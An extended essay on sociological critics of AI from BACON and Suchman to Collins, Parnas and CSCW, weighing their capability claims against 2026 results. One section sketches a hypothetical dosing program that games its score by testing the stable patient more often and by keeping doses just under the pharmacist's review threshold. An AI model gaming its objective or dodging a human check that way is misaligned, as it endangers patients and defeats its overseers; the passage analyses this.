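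The program BACON looked for laws in tables of numbers. Given each planet's distance *D* from the Sun and the time *P* it takes to go round, BACON searched for a combination of the two that stays constant. It tried dividing one quantity by another if they rose together, and multiplying them if one rose while the other fell. Distance and period rise together, so it tried *D*/*P*. This falls as *D* rises, so it multiplied those two and got *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplied again and got *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law of planetary motion, and BACON found it without colleagues, patrons or religion. Slezak reasoned that if social causes are essential to scientific knowledge, BACON should not have been able to find the law.

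The argument depends on how much the strong programme claimed. In his 1976 statement of the programme, reproduced in the course notes *SOCI 325*, David Bloor calls for an account of what causes belief and says that causes "apart from social ones" will contribute to it. Finding a non-social cause therefore does not refute the programme. A discovery with no social causes at all would be a more serious challenge, so it mattered a good deal whether BACON had made one.

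Simon claimed that the programs started from essentially the same initial conditions as the human discoverers and made the same discoveries. Collins, who replied to Slezak in the same issue, did not accept this. *Simulating What?* (Collins 2011) restates his objection that BACON did only the calculation in the middle of the job. Before the calculation, someone has to decide which observations are data and which are noise, and afterwards someone has to judge what other scientists will find credible. His example is Robert Millikan, who measured the charge on the electron and ignored results that did not fit his belief that charge comes in whole units. A rival had data that supported the opposite view. Nobody knows what result a program like BACON would have produced from both men's complete notebooks.

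Collins has the stronger argument here, because the programmers gave BACON a clean table that already contained the right two columns. But he agrees that the calculation is part of science, that human scientists find it extremely hard, and that people usually take it as a sign of genius. The programs had shown that one admired part of discovery does not need society while it is being carried out. This was a weaker result than Slezak wanted, though it would still have been unwelcome to some sociologists.

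Slezak and Simon both used the programs as evidence in a dispute about people. A University of Cambridge reading guide for students lists the debate under scientific discovery. Slezak was worried about education. In *Sociology of Scientific Knowledge and Science Education Part 2* (1994), he accused Latour and Woolgar of an "extravagant deconstructionist nihilism" and considered how their views would affect science teaching. Simon wanted a theory of human thought. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, quotes his 1992 remark that such programs work "in humanoid ways". BACON stopped when it had found a law and did not use the law for anything. The debate was not about whether a program that could make discoveries might also be hard to control.

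### One dosing program, described twice

The same machine can fit both the critics' way of describing a program and the way that later became common in AI risk. A hypothetical example is an expert system that recommends doses of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing if too much builds up in the blood. The program applies its rules to a patient's weight, age and kidney function and prints a dose. The hospital's laboratory later measures the drug level in the patient's blood, and a clerk types in the result.

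A description of the dosing program as a social artifact begins with the people who supplied its rules. Simon told Creative Computing (1983) that the knowledge in Caduceus, a real diagnostic program of the time, came from textbooks and clinicians. The dosing rules come from the same sources. One clinician said she was careful with frail patients. The knowledge engineer needed something a computer could check, so he wrote a rule for everyone over 75, which misses a frail man of 60.

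The program also depends on human labour to stay useful. A nurse weighs the patients, a clerk enters the weights, and a pharmacist checks each dose before it goes to the ward. Suppose the clerk enters a weight in pounds in a box meant for kilograms, so a 70-kilogram man is recorded as weighing 154 kilograms. At 5 milligrams per kilogram, the program recommends 770 milligrams instead of 350. The pharmacist has never seen such a dose and telephones the ward. The hospital's figures on the program's accuracy do not include her call. If she had been on leave and the man had lost his hearing from the overdose, the doctor would have said that he followed the program, the vendor that the program only gave advice, and the manager that the clerk should have been more careful.

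Describing the expert system as a goal-directed agent requires naming an objective, such as keeping the share of blood readings within the safe range as high as possible. The system does nothing to pursue that objective. If a doctor ignores the recommended dose, it does not look for another way to raise the share. Only the people who wrote the rules and bought the software have that objective. The term "agent" therefore describes this system only loosely, and the critics lost little by doing without it.

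Suppose the hospital replaces it with a program that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one with the highest expected share of readings in range. The new program also schedules the blood tests, and has ten to divide between two patients. Each reading has a 95 per cent chance of being in range for the first patient, who is stable, and a 40 per cent chance for the second, who has failing kidneys. With five tests each, the expected share is (5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.40) / 10, or 67.5 per cent. With nine tests for the stable patient and one for the other, it rises to 89.5 per cent, although neither patient's treatment has improved and the one in danger is now tested only once.

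The pharmacist could become a problem for this program as well. If she reviews only doses above a certain size, and often cuts them so far that the next reading falls below the range, the program will score higher by keeping its recommendations just under that size. To do this, it only has to predict well enough what happens to large doses, and it doesn't need a concept of a pharmacist.

| Description | Questions it makes askable | Questions it hides |
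|---|---|---|
| Social artifact | Whose patients and habits did the rules come from? Who corrects the data, and who pays for that work? Who takes the blame for a wrong dose? | Does the program choose its actions by their predicted results? What would it do if it could also schedule tests? Does it become safer or more dangerous as its predictions improve? |
| Goal-directed agent | What exactly does the score count? Which actions raise it without helping a patient? Does a human correction lower it? | Who chose the score, and what did they gain from it? Whose unrecorded work makes the readings true? Why did the hospital want the program at all? |

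In the artifact description, the pharmacist does safety work that nobody credits to her. She is also in the agent description, as a check that the program scores better by avoiding. A hospital that used only the artifact description might hire a second pharmacist but never notice that blood tests were shifting to the healthier patients. If it used only the agent description, it might correct the score and then trust the program enough to dismiss the pharmacist who had been catching the clerk's mistakes.

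### Things that act without wanting anything

An obvious objection to this division is that one school of STS, actor-network theory, had been saying since the 1980s that things do act. Vaux associates the school with Latour, Michel Callon and John Law. As a rule of method, it counts anything that makes a difference to what others do as an actor, and it uses the same vocabulary for people and objects. Latour's best-known example is the mechanical door-closer. It does a porter's job, but a stiff one also forces people to push hard and shuts out anyone too weak to do so. The approach is still used to study AI. Lindgren and Holmström's *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* calls for researchers to treat technological and human actors as social actors "on equal terms".

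In actor-network theory, a thing is an actor if it makes a difference, whatever brings that difference about. The box for the patient's weight is therefore an actor in the hospital, although it has no objective. A clear label saying "kilograms" would have changed what the clerk typed, and so perhaps whether a man kept his hearing. Someone looking only for objectives would miss this useful point.

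One can tell goal pursuit from this kind of agency by blocking the usual route to a result and seeing whether the thing finds another. If a door-closer jams, the door stays open. If the second dosing program can no longer use the test schedule, it will search its remaining actions for another way to raise the share, perhaps by recommending that doctors move the difficult patients to a different drug. Actor-network theory has no special category for things that pass this test, because its founders wanted a vocabulary that did not sort actors in advance. The study of AI risk depends on that category, so when an actor-network theorist and a risk researcher both say that a machine "acts", they agree much less than they seem to.

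Describing AI as a social product does not rule out that it is also an agent with goals. A sheepdog is the product of breeders, farmers and the price of wool, and it still pursues sheep. The critics' own statements mostly fit this. Suchman told her audience in 1986 that she did not want to argue that intelligence and conversation were "a priori unique to persons". She wanted to study how people had come to apply those words to machines. Woolgar went further. He saw using AI to reopen the question of whether there is anything distinctively social about human behaviour as one of the more important options. A sociologist who pursued that question might have ended up studying how machines behave, including their goals.

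On a stricter reading of Woolgar, "has a goal" is, like "intelligent", only a label that people negotiate, and there is no further fact about whether a program has one. Even so, a hospital using the program would need to know where its blood tests were going, and it could find out by counting them. Collins came closest to ruling out the agent view, because he argued that machines lack something that human action requires. His argument depends on what machines can do, so better machines can test it. Woolgar, Suchman and Forsythe set the agent view aside for reasons of method, and better programs would not by themselves give them a reason to return to it. Doubt about what machines can do therefore explains less of the critics' separation from machine ethics and AI risk than it first seems to.

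One of the opening scenes of Edwards's *The Closed World* comes from *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer network starts a nuclear war and builds machines to hunt the survivors. Edwards reads the film as evidence of how Americans imagined computers, war and themselves in the last decade of the Cold War. He leaves aside the question of whether anyone could build such a computer.

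## What the critics said machines could not do, and how those claims stand in 2026

Edwards did not address that question, but Parnas, Smith and Collins all said what they thought computers could not do. Their doubts were of different kinds. "AI does not work now" is a claim about the systems of a particular year, so a better system built later does not refute it. "This method cannot work" is a claim about one way of building AI, such as writing down experts' rules, and only a success by that method counts against it. "No machine can" is a much stronger claim, and a single machine that does what the claim rules out refutes it.

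### The claims and the reasons for them

Parnas divided AI in two. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is rule-based programming, the technique behind expert systems. A speech recogniser based on probability theory would be AI-1 but not AI-2. Parnas had seen outstanding AI-1 work, but he found no common technique in it that he could apply to missile defence. He thought AI-2 was dangerous. Whenever he examined one of its successes closely, he found that the rules covered a few obvious cases and the author had left the others as "extensions for future researchers". He argued that because programmers kept patching the rules, nobody could know when such a program would fail. This criticism of rule-based programming does not rule out success by other methods.

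He also doubted automatic programming, the hope that people would write only a specification and a computer would find the program. He pointed out that in the 1940s the phrase had meant a machine that punched holes in paper tape for the programmer, and that later it meant translating languages such as FORTRAN into machine code. He said it had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. He wrote that if someone gave the computer a description of the result instead of a procedure for producing it, the resulting program was usually "woefully inefficient".

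In *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk to physicians campaigning against nuclear war, Smith (1985) declined to argue that building responsibility and morality into computers was inherently impossible. He said that nobody knew what human responsibility consists of, and that AI at the time was "about as far from this as mosquitos are from flying to the moon". He added that even a responsible machine built in a thousand years would sometimes do the wrong thing, because any reasoner, human or not, works from a simplified model and the world will contain something the model leaves out. In 1960, for example, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack when its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith also claimed in passing, more boldly, that telephone companies could model their lines and how much people used them, but that it would be "impossible to model the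 content of the telephone conversations themselves".

Collins gave the most developed reason for doubt in *Artificial Experts* (1990), where he argued that a community always knows more than anyone can put into symbols. Collins and Thorne (2026) retell one of his examples in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Scientists who tried to build a certain gas laser from the circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential, but they could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered. Physicists later explained the difference in terms of inductance and wrote it down, so a programmer could now put it into a program. But by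 the time one piece of knowledge has been written down, researchers are relying on newer ones that have not.

Collins also argued that following a rule well often means knowing when to break it. A soldier can make the same salute every time, but a greeting that suits one occasion may come across as a joke or an insult on another. So he doubted that programmers could give a machine social skill by typing in rules. He thought a machine would have to be capable of joining a society before it could pass as a member of one, but he did not rule out that a machine could someday do so.

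According to Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, became notorious for predicting that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. Dreyfus reasoned that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, whereas a computer has to work through moves and countermoves, which multiply until no computer can follow them all. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It did not have to follow every move, only to look a little further ahead than earlier machines had and estimate how strong the resulting positions were. Dreyfus had described how people play chess, which did not limit how a machine could play it.

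### From doubt to priorities

Someone who expects programs to stay brittle will worry that people trust them too much, as when a general lets software identify an attack or a hospital replaces its pharmacist with software. To that person, planning for extremely capable machines looks premature and may look like advertising.

The field's history gave people some reason to suspect that warnings about powerful machines were bids for research funding. When Simon and Newell published their predictions in 1958, the mathematician Richard Bellman complained that they were "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they were acting responsibly by alerting society's leaders to developments only a decade away. Garvey argues that the predictions also persuaded ARPA, now DARPA, to start funding their research. The predictions contributed to a national alarm about jobs, too. A government bibliography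 listed more than 800 publications on automation between 1956 and 1963, and in 1964 a committee petitioned President Johnson to act. By the late 1960s the promised machines had clearly not arrived, and the fear faded. Feigenbaum later raised a new alarm, this time about Japan.

But a forecast that brings in money can still come true, as Simon and Newell's chess prediction did about thirty years late. Garvey's history explains why people make such forecasts but cannot show that any particular one is wrong. So a critic who concluded that nobody needed to plan for powerful machines was still relying on doubts about what machines could do.

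### Conversation, software and mathematics

Those doubts have fared worst on open-ended conversation. Large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text how to continue a passage, can now converse about almost anything. Collins and Thorne, who are skeptical of the industry's claims, call them "at worst, astonishingly convincing zombies". Smith's claim about telephone conversations has failed, at least as he put it. He was talking about what engineers could model, and they now have statistical models that can take part in a conversation. This is true even if, as one could argue on his behalf, the models capture the words and not what the speakers mean.

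Collins's doubts are harder to judge. His claim about typing in rules held for the expert systems of his day, and language models do not refute it, because nobody writes out their rules for conversation. His condition that a machine must be able to join a society is harder to defend, because the models became fluent by reading, with no family, school or colleagues. Collins replies that learning from what people write comes much closer to human socialisation than earlier methods did, and he and Thorne count the models' success as partly "a triumph of sociology of knowledge". They have a point, since the systems did improve when their builders stopped extracting rules from experts and used a society's writing instead, and his theory offers a reason why. Still, few readers of the 1990 book would have guessed that a machine could get so far by reading alone. If every machine that succeeds is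 then said to have been partly socialised, the condition excludes nothing.

Whether the models have tacit knowledge, the kind that a person cannot fully put into words, depends on how it is defined. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that they can acquire it under the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 definition. Collins holds that the most important kind depends on belonging to a group. Testing what a model can do will not settle which definition to use, so nobody can say whether the critics were right on this point.

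Software is a better test of Parnas's claims. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reports each model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR cautions that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

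A programmer can now describe a result in English and get a working program. English may be the highest-level programming language yet, in which case Parnas was right that "automatic programming" is a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language. But he expected little of programs generated from a description of the result, and for ordinary software he has been proved wrong. He made a more specific claim about real-time systems such as missile defence, which METR's figures do not settle. He also said that 20 more years of research would not enable him to build the missile-defence software, and by 2005 nobody had proved him wrong.

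His objection about trust has held up much better. On tasks at its 50% time horizon, a model fails as often as it succeeds, and that success rate is no use to anyone who needs software to work the first time. By his definitions, language models are AI-1 and not AI-2, because they do not run on experts' rules, but as with rule-based programs, nobody can tell when they will fail.

Smith's comparison with mosquitoes is fair for the machines of 1985. Judging whether it still holds in 2026 would require a test of responsibility, and Smith himself said that nobody knew what responsibility was.

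In a newer version of the doubt, Collins and Thorne write that language models have reached PhD level at searching the literature but not at original thought, and that they fail on new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. One test that bears on this claim is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of unpublished research-level problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch replaced it with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

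This counts heavily against the claim about new questions, though it does not test everything Collins means by originality. Mathematicians chose the problems, much as Simon's programmers gave BACON a table with the right columns. Collins and Thorne can also accommodate such successes, because they allow that machines can contribute to a "hypernormal" science, one in which researchers agree so completely about procedure that they advance by solving set puzzles. But they also write that any field in which computers contribute new knowledge "must be close to being hypernormal". If a machine's success is enough to show that a field was hypernormal, no success could count against their view.

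### The sceptics' replies

Collins and Thorne do not deny that the models have improved, but they argue that much of the apparent gain in cleverness comes from people writing down the solutions to more problems or correcting the models by hand. Their main evidence is a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the standard version, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B. The contestant should switch, because door A still has its original one-in-three chance of hiding the car, which leaves B with a two-in-three chance.

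In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT the Monty Hall problem but said the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching. A year or so later models were getting this right. Collins and Thorne suspect that people had discussed the glass doors online, or that developers had inserted the answer. To test models on a version nobody had discussed, in April 2025 they asked 20 of them about survivors of an apocalypse who play the game with a car and two goats. All 20 recommended switching. Collins and Thorne also explained the original problem to some people and then asked them the new question. They discarded four of the 14 replies, and the other ten all raised the possibility that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and needs no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with door A, which has a two in three chance of hiding one.

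The contrast is striking, but the test was small. Two of the discarded replies gave only an answer, without mentioning the value of a goat, and many of the 20 models came from the same few companies. "Switch" is also a reasonable answer to someone who appears to be asking a famous puzzle with irrelevant details added.

Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the apocalypse version within a year or two, because their own paper will have put the answer into the written record. But models would also handle it if they had become better at reasoning, so success alone would not show which explanation was right. Researchers could separate the two by keeping a stock of unpublished variations and trying a few on each new model. Collins had already tried something similar, with ordinary doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled that version perfectly, and Collins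 and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

They say openly that AI's critics had declared most of its startling breakthroughs impossible. Collins thinks the critics should carry on anyway, as a "red team" that tells AI's builders what they will never manage, because everyone learns something when the critics are wrong. This is a good way to study intelligence, but a poor way to decide which dangers to prepare for, because wrongly saying that machines will never do something could leave people unprepared for serious harm.

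Bender goes further than Collins and calls AI a "parlor trick". She draws on linguistics research to explain that people make sense of language by imagining what its author meant, and that they do this automatically, even when the text comes from a program that has only modelled which words tend to follow which. She also argues that claims about what a model can do are extrapolations from limited tests, and she considers them unsupported without a theory of how the model gets its results.

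The first of these arguments explains why a chatbot may impress someone for no good reason, but not why a program runs correctly or why an answer to a hard mathematical problem is right. People can check those without imagining a mind behind them. The argument about tests is stronger, and the errors in FrontierMath show how flawed a respected test can be. But faulty problems can also lower a score, and the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent is too large for them to explain. Bender's evidence ends in 2025, before the strongest results in software and mathematics.

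Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI models are improving fast but doubt that their effects will arrive as quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to bring about large changes. They argue that the effects depend on how quickly people turn models into useful products and reorganise their work around them, and that this is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to keep control of AI, and they regard catastrophes caused by misaligned systems as speculative. High scores from METR or Epoch do not refute these claims, because they measure models' abilities rather than how organisations use them. A rapid handover of important decisions to AI would be much stronger evidence against the argument.

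### What the social analysis needs

Bender writes far more about labour, accountability and power than about what AI cannot do. Some of these concerns do not depend on her scepticism, because they would remain even if the systems worked. Collins cites a report in Time that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to a firm in Kenya, whose workers labelled the toxic ones for low pay. This would matter just as much if the resulting model worked extremely well. Bender cites research that found face recognition can harm people both when it fails and when it is accurate. A more accurate system would make surveillance more effective.

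In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would make decisions on public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender objects that such decisions require judgement, so the chatbot's choices would be random at best and would more likely repeat old biases. This objection would lose its force if a later system judged tenders better than officials do. She also objects that the officials are avoiding decisions that people elected them to make, which would still apply however much the software improved.

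Most of the critics' social analysis holds up without their failed claims about capability, but their conclusion that nobody has to prepare for very capable machines depends on those claims.

Collins has changed his argument as the machines have changed. In his 2024 paper he worries about language models because they are so fluent. A small child, he suggests, learns what truth is from a family that calls the same thing by the same name, and new scientists learn what to believe in small groups whose members trust each other. A language model takes in the whole internet, including the nonsense. Its developers then try to make up for the missing upbringing by training it on human judgements of its answers, which gives whoever owns the company a good deal of influence over the model's values. *More problems of large language models*, a follow-up to that paper, sorts the models' failures into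 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the sources of their information.

Collins writes that a machine's fluency is a danger as long as the machine can make "the occasional devastating mistake", because people find it harder and harder to resist. His example is the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of innocent people based on faulty accounting software. He finds the spread of such machines "far more terrifying than the singularity", the idea that computers will design ever cleverer computers until they dominate people. He says that slaves at least know they are enslaved, whereas people may not notice that machines have changed their values.

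He still worries about misplaced trust, as the critics of the 1980s did, but his argument no longer requires the machines to be weak. It requires only that they are sometimes wrong, and people will check them less often as their mistakes become rarer. Fewer checks would also make a competent machine with the wrong objective harder to notice.

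## 1984–2000: Where the critics worked and published

Most of the critics earned their living by studying how people built, bought or used existing machines. Companies paid for this research to learn how to introduce their next computer systems, trade unions to protect the members who would have to use the systems, and universities mostly to get publications.

### Anthropologists at Xerox PARC

In her 1986 conference talk, Suchman counted about 200 computer scientists and two anthropologists at PARC. Some members of her laboratory were trying to build machines that could hold a conversation. She called this "a preposterous enterprise on the face of it", but thought it gave her a unique place to study what conversation involves. Xerox paid for all this and gave its researchers a good deal of freedom. Early members of CPSR told Finn and DuPont that PARC's managers did not support their campaigning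 but never threatened them over it.

Suchman (1983) had already studied office procedures, the written steps that supposedly govern clerical work. No set of steps covers every case, so clerks must always work out what a procedure means for the file in front of them. She treated this as "an irremediable fact" about rules, whereas a software designer might have tried to fill the gaps with more rules. A company that sold office machines had good reason to care, because a machine that automated only the written steps would leave out much of the work.

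Her photocopier study depended on having a real machine to film. She asked people who had never used it to make copies in pairs, so that they would talk about what they were doing. She then set out the recordings in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, the few actions it could detect, what it then displayed, and the designer's reasons for that response. By comparing the columns, she could find the exact point where the users and the designer's plan diverged.

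Nobody could fill in those columns for a machine that did not exist. Suchman did draw one conclusion that also applies to future machines: carrying out a plan takes abilities that the plan cannot fully specify, even when everything goes to plan. But she drew it partly from a sociological theory of instructions and could not have reached it from the recordings alone. So fieldwork did not stop her from thinking about future machines, but a researcher whose reputation depends on recordings has little reason to publish about a machine that nobody can record.

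PARC's designers also wanted results they could use. Suchman (1995) recalled in *Speech Acts and Voices* that their demands for the "implications" of her fieldwork at first made her feel inadequate. She later resisted the demands, and later still tried to combine fieldwork with design.

### A field for group work

Suchman found a larger audience in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), which studies how groups work through computers. The field began at a three-day workshop in August 1984, when Irene Greif of MIT and Paul Cashman of DEC, the company that used XCON, brought twenty people from different disciplines to Endicott House in Dedham, Massachusetts. *Workshop on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work* (Cashman and Greif, 1984) documents the workshop with a transcript and readings. According to Grudin's *Computer-Supported Cooperative Work*, the guests shared an interest in how people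 work, and the field's name came out of the meeting.

Human-computer interaction was already an organised field, with a special interest group in the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. Its researchers mostly tested how one person used one program, while researchers in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) wanted to know what happened when colleagues worked together through a program.

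About 300 people, 200 of them from industry, attended the first CSCW conference in Austin in December 1986. The sponsor was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that American companies had formed out of alarm over Japan and that also housed the Cyc project. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence was a cooperating society, and its magazine printed the *CSCW '86 Conference Summary Report* by Krasner, the conference chairman. PARC gave more presentations than any other institution. CPSR held a local meeting at the University of Texas at the same time.

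Some participants wrote on their evaluation sheets that the conference had concentrated too much on research laboratories and lacked "real workers" from big companies. Several wanted more controversy. Krasner concluded that they had perhaps been "too cooperative", and noted that nobody had discussed hostile environments or how groups resolve conflicts. This is not surprising, since the room was full of people from corporate research departments who had come to find out what to build next.

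They valued a tool that a group could use, or a study that told designers something about groups. *From Workplace to Development*, a review of such studies, describes one of how hospital staff scheduled operations. Nurses drew up the schedule, and surgeons then used their status to rearrange it. A designer who had read only the official procedure would not have known this. The review covers only studies whose researchers went to the workplace, a sensible rule that also excludes future workplaces. Blomberg and Karasti (2013) write in *Reflections on 25 Years of Ethnography in CSCW* that the field later expanded its horizons in time and space, so the short time span of the early years was a habit that fieldworkers were able to change.

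### Designing with the people who will use the machine

Scandinavian participatory design came closer to studying machines that did not exist yet. In the 1970s researchers in Norway, Sweden and Denmark began helping trade unions understand and bargain over the computer systems that employers planned to install. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, Pelle Ehn and other researchers worked with the Nordic graphic workers' union to design equipment for newspaper production. The equipment was too expensive or not yet on the market, so they built mock-ups from cardboard and plywood, and typographers acted out a day's work with them. They considered a design good if it kept the workers' skills in use. The project's audience included the union as well as other researchers.

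Participatory design looked perhaps five or ten years ahead, to equipment that an employer might buy. People can study a future machine if enough of their present experience applies to it. A typographer could judge a cardboard mock-up of a layout screen because he already knew how to lay out a page. Nobody had comparable experience of a machine that might outwit its owners, and no union was bargaining over one.

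CPSR's 1990 conference brought the practice to the United States, and CPSR was still publishing the proceedings of later conferences in the series in 1994. American researchers took up the methods more easily than the politics, since American unions were much weaker and most of the researchers worked for universities or companies. Suchman wrote in 1995 that she hoped to find ways to work with a service employees' union and an association of working women. She explained that at PARC she could easily meet individual users of a machine, but not the organisations that represented them.

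### Irvine, Brighton and feminist scholarship

Rob Kling, who studied how organisations adopt computers, worked in the department of information and computer science at the University of California, Irvine. In *Content and Pedagogy in Teaching About the Social Aspects of Computerization*, Kling (1996) considers what computing students should learn about society. He describes courses on ethics as a "high road", because they encourage students to see themselves as influencing the fates of thousands, millions or even billions of people. His own reason for teaching the subject was "much more mundane". Most of his students would work on computer projects for organisations, and they needed to analyse those organisations to do the job well.

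While Kling was writing the paper, a reporter telephoned him about a program that deleted games from office computers. Kling thought it too simple for an employer to answer that it owned the machines, or for a worker to answer that searching them was like going through a desk for playing cards. He wanted students to ask how much managers trusted their staff and whether they were taking work home without pay. He admitted that this was commonplace compared with "global thermonuclear war".

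Kling did not deny that the larger questions were important, but he said that teachers had to choose, and that his was one choice among several. He made it from a weak position. Some computer scientists dismissed courses like his as "soft courses", few departments required them, and he called the professional societies' groups on computers and society "marginal oases" with little support. A course that would help students at work would have been easier to defend than one about planning for machines that nobody had built.

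In Britain, Karamjit Gill founded the journal *AI and Society* in Brighton in 1987. It gave critics and sympathetic engineers a place to publish on AI itself, which the CSCW conferences did not quite do. Much of its early writing was about "human-centred" systems, which were designed to support skilled workers' judgement instead of replacing it. The contributors' universities largely paid for the work and expected an argument or a case study. Like the Scandinavians, the contributors looked a few years ahead and started from the skills people already had.

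Feminist scholars had less of an audience for work on AI. Jansen (2022), in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, recalls that several pioneering studies of gender and science appeared in the mid-1980s, when she began her research on AI. She says it was then close to heresy to suggest that AI models might contain "social fingerprints", and that her articles on AI had "almost no resonance" among social scientists. Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* came out in 1998, when feminist technology studies had its own book series, courses and readers. She addressed it largely to feminist philosophers and STS scholars. Her questions about Soar and Cyc could interest these readers, but answering those questions required systems that already had published descriptions.

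Jansen studied how people described AI's future. She chose AI partly because its promoters usually described it in the future tense, and she analysed their manifestos, interviews and appeals for funding. She argued that stories of a superintelligence with its own destiny distracted people from the military, political and economic interests that were promoting AI. Her approach is a good way to find out how people benefit from telling such stories, but it cannot establish whether the stories will come true, and a sociologist of knowledge would not have expected it to.

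### The dispute over The Coordinator

The best-known argument in CSCW was between two friends from CPSR. One of them, Winograd, had designed an email program called The Coordinator with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister who had gone into business in California. Winograd and Flores took the program's categories from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats utterances as actions, such as requesting, promising or declaring.

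Suppose a manager needs sales figures by Friday. In The Coordinator, she marks her message as a request, types what she wants and enters the date. The clerk who receives it can promise, decline or make a counter-offer. If he promises, the program records the commitment and tracks the deadline. When he reports that he has finished, the conversation stays open until the manager declares she is satisfied. The program cannot force him to keep the promise, but either of them can later show the record.

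In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, Suchman (1993) objected that this carried "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". She presented the paper at a conference in Milan, and the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* published a slightly revised version in 1994. She drew partly on research on recorded conversations, which found that what people mean often depends on how others respond. "Any news on the figures?" may be a request or a reproach, and the reply can settle which. A program that requires a label in advance therefore changes the exchange, although its designers claimed that it only made explicit what was already there.

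Suchman's larger point was about who chooses the labels. She borrowed an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied young drivers in the 1960s. Adults classed them as teenagers, but the drivers called themselves hotrodders and decided among themselves who counted as one and how a hotrodder's car should look. Sacks called this a revolutionary category, because people had taken back the right to describe themselves. Suchman thought The Coordinator took that right away. Winograd and Flores had written that people at work are generally not aware of what they are doing, and that the categories they themselves proposed would help to make offices less "panicked" and "confused". They had also reported that the program worked best where users were confident of their position and everybody knew who had authority. Suchman concluded that it was a tool for reproducing "an established social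 order".

In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) replied that Suchman had mistaken a tool for a theory of human beings. He agreed that no set of categories captures everything people do when they talk, and said that he and Flores had never claimed otherwise. He compared their categories to a notation for dance, which does not stop anyone from studying dance in other ways. He also gave the example of his grandfather, who ran a small business by putting customers' money into one pocket and paying suppliers out of it, until the business grew and he needed proper accounts, especially for the tax authorities. Winograd argued that a company with 10,000 employees needs shared records of commitments for the same reason it needs shared bookkeeping, and that shared rules for keeping these records let people cooperate with colleagues they will never meet.

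He also conceded that the Coordinator and its successors had done much better at managing engineering changes in a large factory than at organising researchers in a telecommunications laboratory, who felt the structure was imposed on them. He accepted that designers could describe people's work successfully only if those people took part, and that it was dangerous to believe any such description captured everything that mattered to them.

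The journal then published twelve commentaries and, in 1995, Suchman's answer. She accepted that general categories can be useful and that "being managerial in itself does not make something oppressive", but she objected that Winograd and Flores presented managers' concerns as everybody's. One commentator had proposed judging such programs by their performance instead of their politics. Suchman replied that someone first has to decide what counts as good performance, and that this decision is political. Even if The Coordinator proved effective, she would want to know whose interests it served.

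Winograd's comparison with bookkeeping is partly right, because large organisations do need common records. But accounting rules also bind the owner, and tax inspectors and outside auditors check the books, whereas nothing in The Coordinator obliged a manager to submit her own decisions to the people below her. Winograd also concedes that users must take part in the design, which is much of what Suchman wanted.

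Her case also has a serious weakness, which the commentators noticed. She had criticised what the designers wrote but had not studied anyone using the program, which is odd because she had made her name by watching people use a photocopier. The field reports she cited suggest that users ignored the features they disliked, in which case the program had less power over them than she feared. She acknowledged the gap but maintained that designers' statements about their products were open to criticism.

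Both of them assumed that any power in The Coordinator belonged to people. A manager could use its records against a clerk, but the program had no aims of its own. In their view, any danger was already present in the offices that had bought the software, and the remedy was to let workers help choose the categories.

### AI researchers in the same building

The critics were rarely isolated from AI, so institutions do not fully explain why these debates stayed so far from machines with goals. Winograd and Agre had started out in the field, knew how planning programs represented goals, and did not need another department to prompt them to think about such machines.

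The design of The Coordinator shows Winograd's reasons. He and Flores wrote that they were not proposing that a computer could understand speech acts by analysing ordinary language, so they asked users to label their own messages. When Suchman wondered why computer scientists kept inventing such categories, Winograd answered that the programs they knew how to build could work only with categories of this kind. An AI researcher who has decided that machines will not understand people soon may well find it more useful to help people understand each other. Winograd's doubt about machines probably came first, and CSCW gave him colleagues and an audience for the work he wanted to do instead.

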